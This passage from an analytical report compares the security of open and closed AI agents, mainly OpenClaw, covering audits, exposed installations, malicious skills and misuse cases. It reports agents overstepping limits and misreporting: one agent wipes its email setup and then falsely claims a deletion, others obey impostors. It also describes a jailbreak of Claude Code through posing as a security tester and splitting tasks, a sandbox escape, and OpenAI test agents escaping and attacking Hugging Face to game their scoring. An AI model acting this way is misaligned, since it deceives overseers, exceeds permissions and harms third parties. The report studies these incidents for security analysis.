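It is much less clear how quickly OpenClaw fixes a typical flaw. Steinberger's post gives totals but no fix times. One widely reported flaw was fixed within a day, but that may be exceptional. Users also have to install the fix. OpenClaw released 106 versions in 230 days, so anyone who updated once a month was about seven versions behind on average.

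### Why the count doesn't rank open and closed agents

No comparable count exists for a closed agent, so nobody can say whether 535 accepted reports is a lot. Even if one existed, the comparison could mislead. Suppose 1,000 people examine an open agent with 200 flaws and find 150, while 20 people examine a closed agent with 400 flaws and find 30. The open agent has five times as many reports but only 50 flaws left, against 370 in the closed one. These numbers are invented, but worse code in the open agent could produce the same report counts, so nobody could tell from the counts alone which agent was safer.

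A falling count is just as ambiguous. Steinberger writes that the number of new reports dropped significantly over the months to April, and he credits this to hardening the system. The new security file could also have discouraged invalid reports, or the people looking for flaws may have moved on to a newer product. The share of reports accepted each month would help distinguish these explanations, but the post gives only totals.

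*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested an open agent, OpenClaw, and a closed one, Claude Code, with attacks through the files an agent reads, such as its memory, standing instructions and skills. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on average against OpenClaw and more than 20% of the time against Claude Code. Claude Code also did less of the useful work it was given. It was clearly harder to attack, but openness may not explain the difference. Claude Code is mainly a coding tool and ran with its own vendor's models, and OpenClaw's results changed greatly when Pirch and colleagues switched it to a more cautious model. The test also measures how well an agent resists planted instructions, not how many mistakes its code contains.

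Some closed agents may share OpenClaw's flaws. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes proprietary agents as often inspired by or forked from influential open projects. A company that forked OpenClaw can use the project's published advisories to fix its own copy, but its customers can't check whether it did.

### Agents of Chaos

The best-known study of OpenClaw examined its agents' behaviour more than errors in its code. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents in February and invited people to try to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a shared Discord server, where its owner and other people could give it instructions.

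An agent called Ash caused the most famous failure. A researcher who wasn't its owner told it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After repeated requests, it reset its whole email setup, which cut off its access to its mail. It then claimed to have deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall everything.

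Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the social security number in one of its owner's emails. When the stranger asked for the full emails instead, Jarvis handed them over, including the number, bank details and medical information. In a third case, an attacker changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner and wrote to Ash in a new channel. OpenClaw agents keep their instructions and memories in text files that they can edit themselves. Ash overwrote those files at the impostor's request and gave him administrator access.

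Shapira's overview of the study lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases in which the agents behaved safely. Ash turned down more than 14 attempts to give it hidden instructions, some of them encoded or embedded in images, and two agents rejected an email from someone posing as their owner.

Steinberger objected that the researchers had switched off OpenClaw's guardrails, given the agents broad control of their machines and used no sandboxing, and had then written as if ordinary users would get the same thing. The revised paper concedes much of this. Contrary to the default settings, the agents had unrestricted command-line access, sometimes with administrator rights, and no limits on their tools. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's advice that agents aren't meant for several users, and they call their setup "homebrewed". They say they wanted to show that such failures can happen, which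 takes only one example, and weren't criticising an unfinished product. They didn't estimate how often the failures occur.

The sandboxing part of the objection is weak. Each agent was confined to a separate virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files, but nothing restricted it inside that machine. A default installation of OpenClaw on a laptop has no sandbox either, so the agent can reach everything on the laptop.

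The rest of the objection explains some of the failures better than others. Limits on commands might well have stopped Ash from destroying its email setup. Jarvis didn't need unusual powers to leak the emails, since any agent that manages a mailbox has to read it. An owner who followed OpenClaw's advice would have kept the stranger off Discord, but strangers can also send email. Pirch and colleagues stayed much closer to the default settings, and none of the four agents they tested could keep one user's private data from another. So the study of Ash and Jarvis is decent evidence that such agents are bad at judging whom to obey, but we can't learn much from it about the risk to a careful single user.

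### The Trail of Bits audit

By September, the security firm Trail of Bits had also audited OpenClaw. It examined the code with help from OpenAI's Codex, and its experts then checked the results. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own announcement, the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The firm had filed 27 private advisories, which suggests that few of its reports were mistaken. The project fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

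Four kinds of mistake recurred, and each is easy to picture in an agent that works in several steps.

- Limits on permissions got lost along the way. A person with read-only access might ask one agent to pass a job to another, which then carries it out with full rights.
- The same thing had several internal names, so a rule that blocked it under one name could miss it under another.
- The program checked one thing and then used a different one, as when a user approves a command on one file and the agent runs it on another.
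- Long-running tasks kept access that an administrator had already withdrawn.

In April Steinberger had listed some of the flaws the project had already fixed, including confused privileges, permissions that widened when a device reconnected, and errors in the approval process. Several of the September findings seem similar. Fixing individual flaws evidently hadn't removed the underlying difficulty of keeping track of who authorised what across a long chain of actions.

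Experts found 24 more flaws after 535 accepted reports, which is some evidence against the idea that a crowd of readers will find most of them. However, some of the flaws may have been introduced recently. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, combined over 16,000 pull requests from 933 contributors, about half of all the pull requests OpenClaw had ever merged. It took almost two months to prepare, so the project was merging well over 200 pull requests a day. Automated tools check them, but people can hardly read that many closely, and an audit of this code quickly goes out of date.

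OpenAI had an interest in the audit's result because it paid for the programme behind the audit, supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger. A favourable finding, such as the absence of critical flaws, therefore deserves a little more caution than the 24 vulnerabilities the project admitted to.

### What version 2.0 leaves off by default

Version 2.0 brought many security improvements. TechSpot lists a way to enter passwords so that they never reach the chat history or the model, limits on which files the agent can open, and approvals that expire if an automated task changes what it does. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer now refuses to put OpenClaw on a network without authentication. This addresses a problem seen in February, when tens of thousands of misconfigured installations were reachable from the internet.

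But the sandbox is still off by default, even though it was the defence that mattered most when Pirch and colleagues compared OpenClaw with its rivals. The new password store doesn't encrypt passwords on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

People install OpenClaw so that it can use their files, accounts and programs. A sandbox blocks some of that access until they configure it, which is a reason to leave it off. Steinberger says that earlier hardening had already taken some features away from ordinary users, mostly to stop threats they would never face. A sandbox can also fail. When Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a virtual machine meant to hold agents, it escaped three times. Still, most agents don't try to escape, and even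 an imperfect sandbox would prevent many accidents.

Version 2.0 also lets several people share a live session with one agent. OpenClaw's developers warn that the sharing controls aren't a security boundary, so OpenClaw still assumes one trusted person per agent. People who see a button for inviting colleagues may not read the warning. Steinberger's best answer to *Agents of Chaos* was that nobody should share an agent with people they don't trust, but the product now makes sharing much easier.

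Because the code is public, anyone can see that the sandbox is off by default, and journalists reported it within days of the release. But the maintainers still choose the defaults, and they preferred convenience. A user who disagrees can switch the sandbox on, and a company can ship a fork with it on, roughly as Nvidia does with NemoClaw.

### Patch the Planet

The OpenClaw audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI and Trail of Bits started in June 2026 to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. Engineers search the code with OpenAI's models, check every finding by hand and usually write the fix. In the first week they worked on 19 projects, filed 51 issues and proposed 64 changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. The projects had already accepted 37 changes and closed 19 issues with a fix. These figures leave out flaws the engineers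 reported privately.

Some maintainers fixed flaws very quickly. The volunteers behind aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report. Overall, though, the programme has found flaws faster than projects have fixed them. Its running tally has since reached 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Projects have merged fixes for 472 of them (23%), another 207 fixes await a decision, and 1,376 issues (67%) have no fix yet.

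Trail of Bits concludes that confirming bugs, judging how serious they are and writing fixes that maintainers will accept is now harder than finding them. Its engineers also noticed that models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical. If many of the people reporting flaws in OpenClaw used such models, that would help to explain why the maintainers rejected 87% of the reports rated critical. Trail of Bits recommends the same remedy Steinberger arrived at, which is to give reviewers a document describing what the project does and doesn't defend against.

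The programme's findings also suggest that people had not read public code very thoroughly before. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's models found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security reviews. The flaw let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that the engineers had found long-lived bugs that several audits and an extensive search with AI had missed. These cases show that a flaw can remain in public code for decades without anyone reporting it, but they don't establish how common such flaws are, because the sponsors chose which successes and comments to publish.

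### Closing code to keep AI scanners out

Criminals can run similar tools on the same public code, and they don't need to write a fix or persuade a maintainer. The 1,376 issues without a fix are therefore a fair argument for keeping source code private. When a search took an expert several weeks, most projects were protected because nobody was likely to bother. A search that takes a day and costs little removes that protection, especially for small projects with no paid maintainers.

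Closing the source of an existing project would only partly keep attackers from studying its code. Everyone who copied OpenClaw would still have the old code, and later versions would share much of it for a long time, so a criminal could search the old copy for flaws that remain in the new product. Attackers can also analyse programs that run on users' own machines. For example, Claude Code's prompts could be read in its compressed package before its source leaked, and AI models are likely to get better at reconstructing source material from such packages.

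A project that closed its source would also lose the outsiders who look for flaws for free. Endor Labs traced its seven flaws through source code that it could download. A company that closed its agent would have to hire people to do that work. It would also no longer qualify for a programme like Patch the Planet, which provides engineers, models and fixes free of charge, but only to open-source projects. A large vendor can afford to replace this help. A volunteer project with OpenClaw's backlog of reports probably couldn't, and would be left with almost no defenders reading its code, though fewer attackers would be reading it too.

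## Misuse and accidents with open and closed agents

The harms recorded in 2025 and 2026 are a separate kind of evidence about openness from flaws in agents' code, because a flaw doesn't hurt anyone until somebody exploits it, and many accidents with agents involve no flaw at all. A useful question about each case is whether a different licence would have changed the outcome.

| Case | Agent | Main cause | Who could have prevented or stopped it |
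|---|---|---|---|
| Installations exposed to the internet | OpenClaw (open) | Unsafe settings | Maintainers through the defaults, and users |
| Malicious skills | OpenClaw (open) | Unvetted extensions | The operator of the skill directory |
| A user's deleted email | OpenClaw (open) | The agent's own mistake | The user, or an approval step in the harness |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Claude Code (closed) | Deliberate misuse | Anthropic, as provider of the model |
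| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's internal test agents (closed) | The developer's own testing | OpenAI |

### Exposed installations and deleted email

OpenClaw's gateway is meant to accept connections only from the user's own machine, but many users have left it reachable from the internet. *ASTELD* (2026), an agent classification scheme that uses OpenClaw as its case study, attributes this to faulty container settings, installation on cloud servers and deliberate choices by users. A stranger who takes over such an installation gets whatever access the agent has.

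The best-known counts of exposed OpenClaw installations come from SecurityScorecard, a company that sells security monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the company's first total as 40,214 installations, of which 12,812 were open to remote takeover. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same research on 9 February but led with 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. The address count is lower because one address can host several installations. A later article, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, uses a newer total from the company. According to *ASTELD*, the figure being cited by late March was about 500,000.

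These figures differ partly because the number kept growing. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* explains that exposure usually falls after a first scan as people install fixes, but in this case new users arrived faster. The company updated its public count every 15 minutes, so two journalists could easily publish different totals. It is harder to explain why the company's post calls 35.4% of installations vulnerable while Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%.

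The number of installations that attackers could take over by known methods seems to have grown much more slowly, from 12,812 in February to somewhat over 15,000 in late March. Their share of exposed installations would then have fallen from about 32% to 3%. The scans may have used different methods, so the real drop could be smaller, but the half-million figure clearly overstates how many users were in immediate danger. None of these totals is a count of victims. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but some of those machines may have been compromised before anyone installed OpenClaw on them.

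People can misconfigure a closed program on their own server in the same way, so the MIT licence didn't cause the exposure. Who runs the software matters more. A vendor that hosts an agent sets up the network once for all its customers, whereas every OpenClaw user has to configure their own correctly. An open licence still makes it easy for thousands of inexperienced people to host an agent themselves. The maintainers can help with safer defaults, as they did in version 2.0's installer, but these don't protect users who never update.

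SecurityScorecard found more exposed OpenClaw installations in China than anywhere else, and Chinese authorities were among those who warned the public about the software. Public warnings are useful for this kind of software because people can run it without registering, so the maintainers have no list of users. A closed vendor usually has one, and can often also push an update or switch off an unsafe feature.

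In another well-known OpenClaw accident, a user's agent deleted her email without any attacker being involved. An agent that tidies a mailbox needs permission to delete messages, so a closed agent with the same access could have made the same mistake. A harness can reduce the risk by asking for approval before each deletion, or by moving messages to a folder where the user can recover them. Users of an open harness can add such a rule themselves, but few will do so before their first accident.

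### Malicious extensions

OpenClaw users share skills through a public directory called ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills then listed were malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. The malicious skills looked like useful tools, such as video summarisers or cryptocurrency trackers, but led people to install software that stole passwords. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled while the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%, so reporting only one of these changes could give the wrong impression.

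Other firms got higher figures. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the Chinese security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The firms looked at a fast-changing directory at different times and may have defined "malicious" differently.

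In these counts, a few accounts published most of the malicious skills. One account published 677 of Antiy's 1,184 skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing malware detectors, contains 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and two accounts contributed 81% of them. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would probably have made the campaign much harder, although the attackers could have opened more accounts.

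Automatic scanners often disagree with one another and can miss skills that human reviewers would flag. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found 65,175 skills in the directory in June. Three scanners had given a verdict on 61,990 of them, and they disagreed about 23,702 (38%). To check the scanners, two annotators with experience in software security judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They decided that 69 needed a closer look, which is a broader category than malicious. The share of such skills that a scanner had flagged ranged from 22% to 61%. These estimates are for a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so they may not hold for the whole directory. Even so, anyone who quotes a number of malicious skills should also name the scanner.

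About 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. Some people surely read a skill's text without leaving either, but this is poor support for the idea that users largely review the contents of a public directory on their own.

ClawHub's publishing rules are separate from OpenClaw's licence. The project could have kept the MIT licence and admitted only reviewed skills. A closed agent with an equally lax directory would presumably attract the same criminals, and Koi says it had already seen this pattern in extension stores for browsers and code editors. Openness helped outsiders measure the damage, because Koi could download and inspect every skill without the operator's help. Such access can end without a change of licence. The directory's public change history and the text of its comments became unavailable while Xiong and Zhang were still working.

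### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

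Claude is trained to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around that training by claiming to be employees of security firms doing authorised tests, and by splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude also exaggerated its findings and reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It could do this because it hosts the model, and could have done the same if the group had connected an open harness to Claude. But some of the intrusions succeeded before monitoring stopped the campaign.

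The marginal risk from a tool depends on what the attackers would have used without it. Anthropic reports that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security-testing tools and wrote their own software to connect these to Claude Code. People who can do that could also write a basic agent loop or adapt a public one, so withholding Claude Code alone would probably have changed little. Withholding any single open-source tool would probably have changed little too, because most of them had substitutes.

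It is much harder to say what the group would have done without Claude. The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, and the group might have done much of that work with more staff. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the intrusions succeeded and that people working by hand would have managed three of them in the same period. Claude would then have added one intrusion, even though it did most of the work on all four. The group could also have used a downloadable model, though that was probably a weaker substitute in 2025. The most useful evidence would be whether the group moved to another model after the bans, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

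### Criminals with fewer resources

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over criminals. Its cases, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, include people affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters who carried out breaches and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. If these users depended on Claude for skills they lacked, a ban would set them back more than it would a state-sponsored group, which has staff to fall back on.

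In a separate analysis, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. The number includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so better monitoring could raise it even if misuse stayed the same.

Nobody can make a similar list for an openly released hacking framework. Its author receives none of the users' requests and has no accounts to close, and download figures count security testers and students along with criminals. To infer which framework an attacker used, investigators have to rely on traces on the victim's systems or on the attacker's machine, if they can seize it.

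Such inferences can be wrong. In July 2026 a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the attacker's framework appeared to be built on an agent harness for security research. Until OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own, a reader could reasonably have classified the incident as criminal use of a hacking framework.

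### What outsiders could learn about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems when they escaped their test environment. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. From more than 17,000 recorded events, it worked out what the agents had done and which passwords and keys they had touched, but it couldn't tell which model was behind them or who was running it.

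To analyze the attack, Hugging Face first sent the records to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. This is one of the clearest practical benefits of openness in these incidents, though it comes from open weights and not from an open harness.

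The missing facts were in OpenAI's records, but OpenAI didn't know them at first either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that it was responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it.

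OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from a hidden message board the agents had used. OpenAI also gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models to help with the analysis.

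OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. It and the researchers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The researchers couldn't run that model or look through OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI assembled their first set of about 285 transcripts. It invited them back twice and provided a much larger set, after which they substantially revised their account.

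Using this access, Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many press accounts had said the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Outsiders couldn't have reached this conclusion alone, because Hugging Face's logs recorded only actions, which could fit either motive.

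The agreed scope excluded the main question for safety, which is how the agents came to behave this way. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. The researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

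Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that AI safety would be solved "in the open", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company is built on sharing open models, so his view is unsurprising, and it is only partly right. An open model did help Hugging Face investigate. But even if OpenAI had published the source code of its test harness, Hugging Face wouldn't have known who was running the agents or why they attacked. It needed OpenAI's logs and transcripts to learn that, and an open-source licence doesn't require anyone to share them.

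### Why the records don't give a fair comparison

Most of the figures on exposed installations and malicious skills come from security companies, which, like the companies that reported OpenClaw's flaws, gain from publicity. Koi, for instance, used its report to introduce its own scanner. But others can check this work by repeating an internet scan or inspecting a public skill.

Misuse of closed agents usually becomes public when the provider decides to report it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its cases, but it chose which to describe, and the September report covers only operations it disrupted. Anthropic also acknowledges in its espionage report that it can see only how people use Claude. The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim noticed it and spoke first. A similar attack on a company with worse logs might never be counted.

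The 500,000 exposed OpenClaw installations are therefore not comparable to the 30 targets of a campaign run through Claude Code, because the installations were only vulnerable to attack, while the 30 organisations faced attempted attacks. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both products, such as the share of users who lost data or money in a year. Anthropic could survey Claude Code's users from its customer list, but OpenClaw has no such list, so someone would have to find its users first.
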